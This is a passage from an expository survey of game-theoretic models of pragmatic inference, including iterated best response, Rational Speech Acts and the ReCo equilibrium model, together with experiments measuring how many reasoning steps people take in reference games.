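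Schwarz raises a similar problem about silence. In the apple-or-pear game, S2 knows that if she permits either fruit, every available sentence would mislead L1. If she can say nothing, and prefers that to causing a false belief, L3 will take silence to mean that either fruit is allowed. S4 can then reliably convey this by staying silent, and has no reason to use the long sentence.

An extra state can distort a prediction as much as an extra message can. "Everybody is allowed to take an apple or a pear" normally gives each person a free choice, but it is also literally true if some people may take only apples and the others only pears. Because it is the only one of Franke's alternatives that is true in that mixed state, the procedure assigns it that meaning and no longer predicts free choice. Franke excludes the mixed state because people may presuppose equal rights, but he has no independent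 test for when they do. A modeller can at least check how much a prediction depends on such decisions by adding or removing a plausible message or state and rerunning the chain.

### Two chains with different endings

In the apple-or-pear game, suppose the listener thinks that "apple only" is slightly more likely than each of the other two states. L1, hearing the long sentence from a literal speaker, now guesses apple only instead of being undecided between apple only and pear only. When only apples are allowed, S2 can then use either "an apple" or the long sentence, and when either fruit is allowed she still picks at random among all three. L3 therefore takes the long sentence to mean apple only, and so does every later listener. The speaker can never convey that either fruit is allowed, and the success rate stays at about 67%.

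The chain from L0 still reaches the free-choice reading, provided that L2 takes the surprising sentence literally and ignores the prior. The two chains then end at different fixed points. A speaker from the L0 chain and a listener from the chain that starts with a speaker succeed 67% of the time, or 61% if they exchange roles. Both players reason correctly from the same literal meanings, but one starts the reasoning with a listener and the other with a speaker.

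Franke reports a milder case, where a speaker says, "If you eat an apple and a pear, you will feel better." The alternatives are the corresponding sentences with "an apple", "a pear" and "an apple or a pear". The chain from S0 concludes that one of the fruits would also help on its own and the other would not. The chain from L0 leaves open the possibility that each would help on its own. Both succeed two-thirds of the time, the most four sentences can achieve with six equally likely states, so the payoff doesn't favour either. Franke knows of no natural condition that guarantees agreement between the chains and considers the question marginal for linguistics. It matters more to a designer who writes only one of the players. Running both chains and comparing their final lists takes little effort.

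### Rewarding closeness to ordinary usage

An alternative is to state what the players are trying to achieve and search for an equilibrium of that game. *Regularized Conventions* does this with a model called ReCo. Its players want to communicate successfully, and they also pay a penalty for departing from the default meanings of the words:

speaker's objective = EU_S(S, L) − λ_S × KL(S ‖ D_S)

listener's objective = EU_L(S, L) − λ_L × KL(L ‖ D_L).

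S and L are the players' strategies, now probabilities of choosing each message or interpretation. EU_L is the success rate, and EU_S is the success rate minus the average message cost. D_S and D_L are the default strategies, which describe how people would speak and interpret if they ignored the context. The defaults may be the literal behaviour of S0 and L0, or they can come from data on how people use words. The weights λ_S and λ_L set how much departures from the defaults matter.

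KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the speaker it is the sum, over states and messages, of

S(m | t) × log [S(m | t) / D_S(m | t)].

The penalty is zero if the speaker keeps to the default. In Game A, when all of Kiki's friends are metalheads, the default is to toss a coin between "some" and "all". If the speaker always says "all" instead, the penalty is λ_S log 2 ≈ 0.69λ_S. The penalty is infinite if she uses a word in a state where the default never uses it, so the reversed pair is impossible with literal defaults, however small the weights.

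The players find their strategies step by step, with a procedure that researchers first developed for games such as Diplomacy, where a program has to play well with people who have their own habits. Let S̄ and L̄ be the averages of all the strategies so far, both starting at zero. After n steps, the next strategies are

S(m | t) ∝ exp{ [P(t) × (L̄(t | m) − C(m)) + λ_S log D_S(m | t)] / [1/(ηn) + λ_S] }

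L(t | m) ∝ exp{ [P(t) × S̄(m | t) + λ_L log D_L(t | m)] / [1/(ηn) + λ_L] }.

The first term in each numerator is the player's expected gain from an option, given how the partner has behaved on average. The second pulls the player back to the default. The step size η is 0.1 in the paper, and the term 1/(ηn) makes the players cautious at first and fades as n grows. The strategy stays at the default if λ is very large and depends only on the gains if λ is zero.

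With equal priors and no costs, this looks much like Rational Speech Acts. The main differences are that each player responds to the average of all earlier rounds, not just the last one, and that both players are less likely to choose an option that is improbable by default.

### What the search guarantees

The paper shows that the players' average joint behaviour converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the game with penalties. In such an equilibrium, neither player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium. The paper also shows that a player's distance from the default shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so a modeller can control how far meanings may drift by choosing λ.

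The number of steps is therefore no longer part of the theory. In Rational Speech Acts, L2 and L4 listeners make different predictions, so the modeller has to choose a level. In ReCo, more steps only bring the players closer to the resting point. The paper uses 2,000 steps, which take milliseconds.

Neither guarantee determines which equilibrium the players reach or ensures that it is the best one. In the game with Ann, Ben and Cat, the default favours neither perfect code, so players who start at the default stay at 50%. A random nudge would send them to one of the codes, which is enough for a designer who programs both players, but two strangers with different nudges would be no better off than before. For the four small reference games described below, the paper ran the search from ten random seeds and kept the run with the highest total for the two objectives. The 2023 preprint of *Regularized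 Conventions* also included a limit on a player's regret at not having used the best fixed strategy throughout, but the 2024 conference version leaves it out.

### The manner game again

With the same priors and costs as above, ReCo pairs the short message with the frequent state and the long one with the rare state. By default, both messages are equally likely in both states and the listener interprets each as either state with equal probability, so the default favors neither pairing.

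The update rule explains how this code arises. At first only cost affects the speaker's choice, so she leans toward the short message. Her gain from using it is multiplied by the probability of the state, so she leans twice as strongly in the frequent state as in the rare one. The listener initially thinks the frequent state more likely after either message, because its prior is higher, but slightly less so after the long one. Once the gap between these two beliefs exceeds 0.1, the difference in cost, a speaker in the rare state does better with the long message. Using it widens the gap, and the code becomes fixed. If the costs or the priors are equal, the process never starts, which matches the limits of Parikh's payoff criterion.

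The reversed code, with the long message for the frequent state, is also an equilibrium when the weights are small. The speaker loses 0.167 on average instead of 0.133, but neither player could gain by switching strategy alone. As with iterated best response, the players avoid this equilibrium because of where they start.

The result also requires small weights. The update rule allows one to calculate where the players come to rest, here with the same weight for both of them and literal defaults:

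| Listener's belief | Weights of 0.1 | Weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Game A: "some" means not all | 99% | 57% |
| Manner game: the long message means the rare state | 96% | 46% |
| Apple or pear: the long sentence means either fruit | 89% | 32% |

The last row is encouraging because Rational Speech Acts never produced the free-choice reading, and slightly different priors would change the 89% only a little. But "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert" has the same truth table, so ReCo also assigns 89% probability to her loving both. A modeller who searches for an equilibrium directly still has to choose the right messages and states.

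With large weights, the players hardly use the context. The defaults matter at least as much as the weights. Swapping the defaults of "some" and "all" would make the search select the reversed code in Game A.

### How well the search predicts people

*Regularized Conventions* tests the model on two kinds of human data. The first comes from four small reference games by the psychologist Michael Frank, in which people judged how likely each word was to mean each object. The paper correlates the average judgments with each model's probabilities, where 100% is a perfect linear relationship. The third column gives the results for a listener who makes a single best response to a literal speaker.

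| Game | Literal listener | Single best response | Rational Speech Acts | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 73.57% | 90.04% | 95.07% | 95.96% |
| Simple | 70.10% | 88.16% | 96.02% | 96.02% |
| Complex | 83.86% | 97.83% | 94.74% | 98.18% |
| Twins | 97.61% | 93.43% | 97.61% | 97.61% |
| Oddman | 94.97% | 94.97% | 94.97% | 94.97% |

In the paper's figures, ReCo improves on Rational Speech Acts and its relatives in one of the four games and ties with standard Rational Speech Acts in the other three. In Twins, one of those three, the rate-distortion version of Zaslavsky and colleagues does better than both, with 98.98%. The paper nonetheless claims that ReCo improves modestly on these methods overall and in three of the four games.

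ReCo improves the fit only in the game with the same structure as Game B. In Game B's terms, the best-fitting Rational Speech Acts model gives a 72% probability that "red hat" means the target, an inference that takes two steps of reasoning. ReCo, with a weight of 1 for the speaker and 0.1 for the listener, gives only 55%. For the easier inference, that "purple monster" means the distractor, Rational Speech Acts gives 76% and ReCo gives 84%. So ReCo fits better here because it predicts that people mostly draw the one-step inference and largely miss the two-step one. The single best response predicts the same pattern and does nearly as well in this game, at 97.83%. The better fit is therefore evidence about how many steps people reason, but hardly any evidence that they search for an equilibrium.

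ReCo has two adjustable weights, and Rational Speech Acts has α and the depth. The paper reports each model at the settings that best fit the judgments used to score it, so a lead of less than one percentage point doesn't show which model is better.

The second test uses Colors in Context, a collection of 46,994 descriptions from 948 games in which one person described one of three colours to another, with a tenth of the data used for testing. Here the default strategies are neural networks trained on the human descriptions, and the models must identify the colour the speaker meant. The reasoning compares each description with 15 alternatives generated by the speaker network.

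| | Literal listener | Single best response | Rational Speech Acts | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 83.34% | 74.28% | 83.41% | 83.62% |

ReCo's lead over the literal listener is 0.28 points, or about 13 descriptions out of some 4,700. Random variation in a sample of that size is about half a point either way, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The literal listener is also unusually hard to beat, because its network takes all three colours as input and has already learned to use the context, so further reasoning may have little to add.

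The only large difference is between the single best response and the other methods. The single best response is nine points worse than not reasoning at all, which suggests that always choosing the best option discards useful information when the default meanings are graded. The results therefore favour graded responses over exact ones much more clearly than they favour equilibrium search over recursion. The correlations and accuracies are the same in the preprint and the conference version.

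ReCo's accuracy depends on its weights in this test too, ranging from roughly 70% to 85% across the settings that the paper plots for the validation data. For the four small games, the fit is good over a wide range of speaker weights. These tests show that a modeller can replace a fixed number of reasoning steps with an explicit objective without losing accuracy.

### When the defaults are not quite shared

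Equilibrium search can do much better than recursion when only success counts and both players have exactly the same defaults. *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (Kang, Wang and de Melo, 2020) studied two neural networks that had developed their own code over a million rounds. The speaker learned to send strings of up to five symbols, and the listener learned to choose between two objects of various colours and shapes. The code mostly described colour. When the objects had the same or similar colours, the speaker sent nearly the same string for both, and the networks succeeded only 53% of the time.

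Kang and colleagues then treated these habits as the default and let the networks reason about each new pair of objects. In one method, the players list every pair of strategies that would communicate perfectly and score each pair by its probability under their habits. If one pair is best for both players, they use it. A second method adds that, when no such pair exists, the speaker can safely use a string for an object if the string stands for that object in every remaining equilibrium.

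| Accuracy on similar objects | Both know the other's habits exactly | Each has an imperfect model of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Speech Acts | 55% | 54% |
| Iterated best response | 81% | 69% |
| Equilibrium search | 75% | 58% |
| Equilibrium search with the extra rule | 94% | 70% |

Kang and colleagues explain that iterated best response falls short of the best method because its early rounds rule out some options that are not the best at that moment but might belong to the best code overall. The search keeps those options available, but the players move further from their habits. Successful speakers using the extra rule sent strings that had an average probability of 0.36 under their habits, compared with 0.43 for iterated best response. Listing every strategy is also feasible only for small games, since Game B already has 729 pairs.

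The right-hand column is more like play between strangers. Each network reasoned with its own copy of the partner, trained to imitate it, and these copies were about 97% similar to the originals. Because of that small discrepancy, the best method dropped 24 points and lost nearly all of its lead over iterated best response. A player who searches for an equilibrium relies on the partner to search the same game from the same defaults, unless the two can agree on a code beforehand.

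## How many steps of reasoning people take

Modellers who assume one or two steps of reasoning may be making any of three claims: that people reason only that far, that a model that stops there fits what people do, or that stopping there is enough to be understood. Each claim could be true without the others. A model can match average behaviour even if few individuals reason the way it describes, and people who reason only one or two steps may misunderstand each other as a result. The experiments support the three claims to very different degrees.

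### Guessing numbers

The classic measurement of reasoning depth comes from a game without language. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects 33 picks 22, someone who expects 22 picks 15, and so on down towards the equilibrium at 0. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in the 1990s, first guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and very few were close to 0.

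Crawford and colleagues surveyed this and other games and concluded that when people first respond to a game, they mostly reason between one and three steps from a naive starting point. The estimates vary somewhat between settings and groups of people. They do not claim that level-k models describe every departure from equilibrium, and they call for more work on whether an estimate from one type of game applies to another.

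The number game measures steps of reasoning well because each level gives a different answer. Signalling games distinguish the levels much less well. In Game A, everybody above level 0 behaves identically, so a person who uses "some" and "all" correctly may have reasoned one step or five, or may have learned the words that way as a child. Crawford and colleagues argue more generally that in simple games the low levels often make the same choices as equilibrium players, and that the difference appears only in more complex games.

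A player who guesses 22 may also be able to reason further. If the others guess between 22 and 50, a player who reasons all the way to 0 and picks it will lose. The game measures how many steps people think are worth taking against these opponents, which may be fewer than they can take.

### Simple and complex trials

Degen and Franke designed their reference games to separate one step of reasoning from two. Game A has the structure of their simple condition, and Game B follows their complex condition. In the simple condition, the target is a robot with a red hat and the competitor is a green monster with a red hat. No message names the robot, so the speaker can describe it only as "red hat", but could describe the competitor as either "red hat" or "green monster".

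Listeners saw a message such as "red hat" and chose an object, while speakers saw a highlighted object and chose a message. On a simple trial, the correct description of the green monster was "green monster", not "red hat". On a complex trial, the correct description of Game B's target was "red hat", not "purple monster". Degen and Franke recruited thirty people online for each role and gave each of them six simple and six complex trials, mixed with 24 others, some with an obvious answer and some solvable only by luck. Participants believed they were exchanging messages with another person, but the experimenters chose the objects and messages. A "correct" choice is therefore the one a level-2 player would make, which is not necessarily what would help a real partner.

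Listeners chose correctly on 79% of simple trials and 54% of complex ones, and speakers on 95% and 50%. Guessing between the two plausible options gives a score of about 50% in either role, so on complex trials speakers were at chance and listeners barely above it. The drop from simple to complex trials supports step-by-step theories. If people went straight to the best equilibrium, both kinds of trial should be equally easy, because both games have a signalling system.

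Speakers did better than listeners on the simple trials and worse on the complex ones, and this difference is harder to explain. Under exact best response, both roles need at least level 1 for a simple trial and at least level 2 for a complex one, and anyone below the required level guesses. Speakers and listeners should therefore have the same scores if both roles have the same mix of levels. The exact theory can match the averages only if nearly all speakers are at level 1 while listeners are spread over levels 0, 1 and 2, and it doesn't explain why a person's depth of reasoning would depend on their role in this way.

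Degen and Franke suggest that people care about how sure they are of success, not just which option is best. The table gives the chance of success that each player expects from the correct choice.

| Player | Simple trial | Complex trial |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | ½ |
| L1 | ⅔ | ½ |
| S2 | 1 | ½ |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| S3 | 1 | 1 |

On a simple trial, S1 is certain that "green monster" will work, because a literal listener can't misinterpret it. L1 is only two-thirds sure that "red hat" means the robot, just as L1 was only two-thirds sure of "not all" in Game A. On a complex trial, S2's best message for the target, "red hat", works only half the time, but L2 is certain that "red hat" means the target. If people choose reliably only when they feel sure, speakers will find simple trials easier than listeners do, and complex trials harder.

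Rational Speech Acts reproduces the speakers' half of this pattern, but not the listeners', without appealing to certainty. At α = 4, the probabilistic S1 makes the right choice on 94% of simple trials and 50% of complex ones, almost exactly as human speakers did. At the same α, L2 would choose the target on 94% of simple trials and 89% of complex ones, while human listeners chose it on 79% and 54%.

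Degen and Franke also argue against the exact theory on the grounds that most listeners chose the target neither always nor exactly half the time. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because with six trials of each kind, a person who guesses at random gets exactly three right only 31% of the time.

### Sorting individuals into levels

In their 2016 follow-up, *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen collected more data per person. They recruited sixty people for each role, gave each one twelve simple and twelve complex trials, and dropped the 15% who made the most mistakes on trials with an identifiable answer. Listeners chose correctly on 77% of simple and 57% of complex trials, and speakers on 82% and 53%. The asymmetry had the same direction as before but was much smaller. The speakers' lead on simple trials fell from 16 points to 5, so a theory shouldn't rely too heavily on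 its size.

Franke and Degen then estimated each person's level from the whole pattern of choices. Someone at level 0 should guess on both kinds of trial, someone at level 1 should solve only the simple ones, and someone at level 2 should solve both kinds. Their statistical model allows for occasional slips and assumes that nobody changes level during the experiment, which is reasonable because performance hardly changed over the trials. The table gives the estimated share of people at each level, with 95% intervals in brackets.

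| Level | Listeners | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% (17–44%) | 12% (4–21%) |
| 1 | 56% (41–70%) | 84% (74–94%) |
| 2 | 14% (5–24%) | 4% (0–10%) |

Most people therefore behaved as if they took one step. These shares almost fully explain the results of the complex trials. If 14% of listeners always find the target and the other 86% guess, listeners will be right 57% of the time, which is the rate observed. In these games, people at level 3 or above would make the same choices as people at level 2, so the bottom row includes them too.

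The measured depth of reasoning also depends on the instructions. In an earlier experiment, Alex Stiller, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank found that people drew simple inferences of this kind but not complex ones. Degen and Franke think the listeners in their own experiment did slightly better because they could see all the available messages and knew that each message named only one feature.

### What a good fit shows

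The best-known evidence for a shallow model is the 2012 experiment with which Frank and Goodman introduced Rational Speech Acts. Each participant saw one display of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and answered one question. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word, such as "blue". A third group also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. The third group's bets measure salience, or how likely people think an object is to be mentioned at all, and Frank and Goodman used them as the listener's prior. With these priors and α = 1, the predictions of L2 correlated with the second group's bets at 0.99.

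Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that most of the displays could not test whether anyone reasoned about the speaker. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object. In another 40%, reasoning could not separate the objects it fitted. Only about 17% were like the example above, in which a speaker who meant the blue circle would have done better to say "circle". Any model that respects literal meaning predicts the obvious answers, and those alone produce a high correlation.

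Sikos and colleagues compared L2 with a literal listener, who takes words literally and otherwise follows salience. They collected new data in three experiments, the first with 3,374 people who each answered a single question. Across all displays, people's choices correlated at 0.89 with the literal listener's predictions and at 0.87 with those of L2. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Both differences were statistically significant.

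One kind of display shows how salience can hide a failure of the model's reasoning. Listeners heard "blue" and saw two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so a listener who reasons about the speaker should lean towards a boot. But 69% of people had picked the mitt when they knew nothing about the word, and 79% picked it after hearing "blue". With that prior, L2 at α = 1 would choose the mitt 58% of the time. It correctly predicts that most people choose the mitt because the prior outweighs its reasoning about the speaker, but the literal listener's prediction of 69% is closer to the observed 79%.

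The critical displays had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Speakers usually chose a word that fit only the object they meant, with 94% using "mitt" for the blue mitt and 90% using "green" for the green boot. A listener who expected this would take either "blue" or "boot" to mean the blue boot. The table gives the share of listeners who did so in displays with these shapes.

| Experiment | After "blue" | After "boot" |
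|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3, with a bomb to disarm | 61% | 37% |

In the third experiment, participants read that a villain had planted a bomb in their city and that choosing correctly would help disarm it. They rated the task more engaging but did not draw the inference more often. Sikos and colleagues suspect that people do not expect an adjective on its own, and that the surprise makes them think harder about it. Neither model explains the difference between the words.

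L0 and L1 make the same predictions in this design, so it can't show that listeners hardly ever reason about speakers. Every object in these displays has exactly two true words, one for its colour and one for its shape. A literal speaker would use each half the time, so L1, who reasons about such a speaker, learns nothing beyond the literal meaning. Finding the blue boot takes two steps, like finding the target in Game B. Only 14% of the listeners in the 2016 study took two steps, so a score near chance is to be expected. Sikos and colleagues have good evidence that few listeners take two steps the first time they see such a game, but no evidence about how many take one.

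A model can also fit people's average choices without describing how individuals reason. Franke and Degen fitted a version of Rational Speech Acts in which every speaker is a probabilistic S1 and every listener a probabilistic L2, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices. But when they estimated each person's level separately, only a small minority of listeners resembled L2. They compare this to a group in which half the people seek risk and half avoid it, so that the group is risk-neutral on average although none of its members is.

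They then compared the models on the individual data, with a penalty for flexibility. The data favoured a free mixture of levels over even a population with 95% of listeners at L2, by more than ten billion to one. Speakers were more uniform. A population with 95% at S1 did slightly better than the free mixture, by about four to one, though one with 99% at S1 did far worse.

Shallow models do fit the data, but their fit is little evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take. S1 and L2 are nearly right if the aim is only to predict average choices in similar displays. Anyone who wants to know how people reason should also compare the model with a listener who doesn't reason, leave out the trials that any model would get right, and look at individuals. The same caution applies to the colour descriptions in *Regularized Conventions*, where reasoning about the speaker added almost nothing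 to a literal listener who could see the context.

### What the pictures gave away

The level estimates rest on the assumption that a correct choice came from correct reasoning. To test this, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, reran the listener experiment with about sixty people, then showed each of them one simple and one complex trial again and asked why they had made their choice. Two annotators sorted the answers.

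On the simple trial, 27% of the explanations described neither a guess nor reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. Most of these participants had looked for the object that most resembled the message. Some picked the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, while the green monster's hat faced the other way. They chose correctly without reasoning about the speaker, and many of them scored as well as the participants who did.

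Mayn and Demberg then changed the pictures but kept the logic of the game the same. In the original, speakers had messages for the two monsters and the two hats but not for the robot or the scarf, so the features without a message also looked like the odd ones out. In the swapped version, the robot and the scarf had messages, and the purple monster and the blue hat did not. In another version, participants saw coloured shapes. The table shows how much better people did on simple than on complex trials, as a difference in log-odds from the regression. The last column converts this into the factor by which the odds of choosing the target over the competitor were higher on simple trials.

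| Version | Effect (95% interval) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.16 (1.47 to 2.94) | 8.7 |
| Swapped features | 0.46 (−0.17 to 1.15) | 1.6 |
| Original pictures, messages for all six features | 1.15 (0.66 to 1.68) | 3.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 1.24 (0.67 to 1.86) | 3.5 |

Swapping the features removed about four-fifths of the effect on the log-odds scale, and the rest could be due to chance. The third version shows the bias most clearly. Its speaker can say "robot", so "red hat" no longer points to the robot, and reasoning cannot solve a simple trial. People still did better on simple trials than on complex ones. Of those who explained their choice by something other than reasoning or guessing, 89% had picked the supposed target.

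The swapped version has its own bias, because the odd one out is now often a wrong answer. Mayn and Demberg expect the true effect in the original game to lie somewhere between 0.46 and 2.16. With coloured shapes, hardly anyone relied on resemblance and the effect was 1.24, close to the 1.28 that Franke and Degen had found. The bias in the original pictures had little effect on the average, but it distorted how individuals were classified. Mayn and Demberg grouped participants once by their scores and once by their explanations. Agreement between the two groupings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for the original pictures and above 0.5 for the shapes. When they applied Franke and Degen's method of assigning levels to their own data, the groups made no sense. A method without preset levels found three groups resembling L0, L1 and L2, and a handful of people who did worse than chance.

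The explanations also suggest that two-step reasoning is more common than the 14% figure indicates. Across the four experiments, 52 people gave the correct reasoning for their complex trial, while 90 said they had guessed. Some of the 52 may have worked out the reasoning only when they saw the puzzle again, after 66 trials. But 44 of them had picked the target the first time, compared with about a third of the guessers, so most probably did reason that way at the time.

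Mayn's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Saarland University, 2026), repeated the listener task with a much larger sample and the less biased shapes. People who did better on tests of logical reasoning, and on tests of working out what others think and feel, also did better in the game. Working memory made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people stop after a step or two because they can't hold a longer chain in mind, since the study could have missed a real effect. The three levels were also rough categories with a lot of variation inside them, not three separate kinds of people.

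In another experiment that bears on what "level 1" means, Mayn told listeners that the descriptions came from a simple computer program that picked any true description at random. This program is the literal speaker S0, and L1 is by definition the best response to it. In Game A, L1 infers "not all" from "some" even with such a speaker. The listeners mostly didn't make that kind of inference and took the descriptions literally.

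That makes it unlikely that the 56% of listeners at level 1 were calculating how often a literal speaker would say "red hat". The explanations that Mayn and Demberg collected suggest that listeners reasoned more as Grice describes, thinking that the speaker would have sent "green monster" if that was what they meant. This reasoning is enough on a simple trial, since the robot has no message of its own. On a complex trial the purple monster has a message too, and the listener has to notice that that message would have been just as ambiguous as "red hat". Level 1 therefore describes these listeners' choices well but not their reasoning.

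The claim that people reason shallowly holds up fairly well. On their first attempts at unfamiliar games, most people take about one step, a minority take two or more, and a substantial group of listeners take none. These shares are rough because they depend on the pictures, the instructions and the method of classification.

### When one step is enough

None of these experiments measured whether people understood each other, since each participant played against messages or objects that the experimenters had chosen. Finding out whether shallow reasoning is enough requires pairing the speakers with the listeners, and the answer depends on the game. The table gives the success rate when both players stop at the same level, except in the last row, which pairs a random speaker with a random listener from the populations that Franke and Degen estimated, assuming that nobody makes mistakes or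 goes beyond level 2.

| Speaker and listener | Game A | Game B | Apple or pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 0 | 62.5% | 58% | 43% |
| Both at level 1 | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| Both at level 2 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Both at level 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated mix of levels | 90% | 73% | 60% |

Game A takes one step of reasoning from each player to solve, Game B takes two, and the free-choice reading of "You may take an apple or a pear" takes three. The estimated mix of reasoning levels closes about three-quarters of the gap between literal talk and perfect communication in Game A, and about a third in Game B. Testing a one-step model only on "some" and "all" will show that it works perfectly there, but not how well it does in a game like B.

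The average for Game B also hides a loss. When the speaker means the target, two literal players succeed half the time, but two level-1 players succeed only a quarter of the time. S1 says "purple monster" half the time, which L1 takes to mean the distractor, and "red hat" the other half, after which L1 has to guess. Each player responds correctly to a literal partner but is paired with a level-1 one. The average still rises because level-1 players always succeed with the other two objects.

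In ordinary conversation, speakers can add words until a description fits only one thing, which the experiments don't allow. Someone who can say "the purple monster with the red hat" solves Game B without any reasoning about the listener. The depth of reasoning a game requires therefore depends partly on how few messages the modeller or experimenter allows. One step may be enough much more often in ordinary conversation than in Game B, but it may not be enough for a system with a small fixed vocabulary or a penalty for every word.

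The free-choice reading of the apple-and-pear sentence is a puzzle for the whole approach. In the model, a listener needs three steps of best response to reach it, and the experiments give little reason to think that many people take three steps in an unfamiliar game. Yet English speakers understand the sentence at once. They may have learned what such sentences convey from hearing them used, in which case the chain of best responses describes at most how the usage could have arisen, and listeners today don't have to work through it. Or they may reach the reading by a shorter route that the model leaves out. Either possibility fits Franke's view that iterated best response describes an idealised competence. But on that view, how easily a person understands a familiar sentence is no evidence of how deeply they reason, and a level estimated from the experiments with monsters and hats is a poor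 guide to which familiar sentences they will understand.

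## Choosing a level when the partner's level is unknown

Most people take about one step of reasoning in unfamiliar games, but some take none and a minority take two or more, so any level a player picks will be wrong for some partners. The table shows the success rate in Game B for every pairing of the first three levels.

| Game B | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| S1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
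| S2 | 67% | 83% | 100% |

In the top right cell, a literal speaker (S0) meets a listener (L2) who expects an S1 speaker. When S0 means the target, she says "red hat" half the time, which L2 interprets correctly, and "purple monster" the other half, which L2 takes to mean the distractor. When she means the competitor, she says "green monster" half the time, which L2 interprets correctly, and "red hat" the other half, which L2 takes to mean the target. When she means the distractor, L2 always understands her. The success rates are ½, ½ and 1, which average ⅔.

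L2 succeeds 67% of the time with S0, and no listener can do better, since L1 is a best response to S0 and also gets 67%. S0 says "red hat" equally often for the target and the competitor, so L2's firm interpretation is as good a guess as any, and L2 loses nothing by overestimating S0's level. Underestimating the speaker's level does reduce success. With S2, L2 always succeeds, while L1 succeeds 83% of the time and L0 only 67%. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for speakers. A player in Game B who is uncertain of the partner's level should therefore choose level 2, which does at least as well as the lower levels with every partner in the table.

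The apple-or-pear game is less forgiving:

| Apple or pear | L1 | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 50% | 44% |
| S2 | 67% | 78% |

These two listeners differ only in how they interpret "You may take an apple or a pear". L3 takes it as permission for either fruit, which suits S2. But S0 says this sentence more often when she permits a single fruit, so L1, who guesses one of the single fruits, does better with her. The listener loses 6 points here by overestimating the speaker's level and 11 by underestimating it.

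### The safer mistake

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which of these two mistakes is worse in general. They study robots that learn what a person wants by watching the person act. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. A person who may walk on it, and is only trying to reach a goal, takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability. A person who wants to teach the robot that the grass is allowed takes the grass. This is Game A with paths in place of words, because the grass, like "all", fits only one state, and the pavement, like "some", fits both. A robot that sees someone on the pavement becomes somewhat more confident that the grass is off limits if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and much more confident if it assumes they are. That extra confidence is a mistake if the person wasn't teaching and just happened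 to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan call the first kind of person and robot literal and the second kind pedagogic. In the numbering used here, the literal person is S0, the literal robot L1, the pedagogic person S2 and the pedagogic robot L3. They prove that in any common-payoff game

EU(S2, L1) ≥ EU(S0, L1) ≥ EU(S0, L3).

The first inequality holds because S2 is a best response to L1, as in Franke's proof that the payoff never falls along a chain. The second holds because L1 is a best response to S0, so no other listener, including L3, does better with S0. A literal listener with a sophisticated speaker therefore never does worse than a sophisticated listener with a literal speaker. The proof works even if S2 is not a best response, as long as S2 does at least as well with L1 as S0 does. In the apple-or-pear game the three values are 67%, 50% and 44%.

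This does not show that a listener should choose L1. The two mistakes involve different partners, and the literal one looks better partly because S2 is a better speaker than S0. A listener can't choose the speaker, so each mistake should be compared with the best reply to the same speaker. By that measure the literal mistake is worse in both games. It loses 17 points in Game B, where the other mistake loses none, and 11 in the apple-or-pear game, where the other loses 6. The theorem does justify L1 for a listener who cares only about the worst case. If the speaker is either S0 or S2, L1's expected utility is at least EU(S0, L1), and L3 can't guarantee more.

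"Literal" is also a misleading name for L1, who infers "not all" from "some". The theorem doesn't support choosing L0, who takes words at face value and does worse than L1 with every speaker in Game B. It also doesn't favour the bottom of the chain, because, as Milli and Dragan note, the same proof works one step higher, where L3 with S4 does at least as well as L5 with S2.

### When people try to teach

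Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three other colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, which gives eight possible sets of rules. Half of the participants earned points only for their own moves. The other half learned that someone would watch their route and apply the lesson to a different grid, earning them a bonus. This second group was more likely to cross several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which loses no points and shows a watcher that the tiles are harmless.

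Milli and Dragan then had the two simulated robots infer the rules from these routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, but not significantly. In theory the pedagogic robot should have done better with teachers, and it did when the teachers were simulated.

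Part of the explanation is that people told to teach don't all do so. For 30% of the teaching group, the literal model described behaviour better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown differences the best reason to choose the literal robot.

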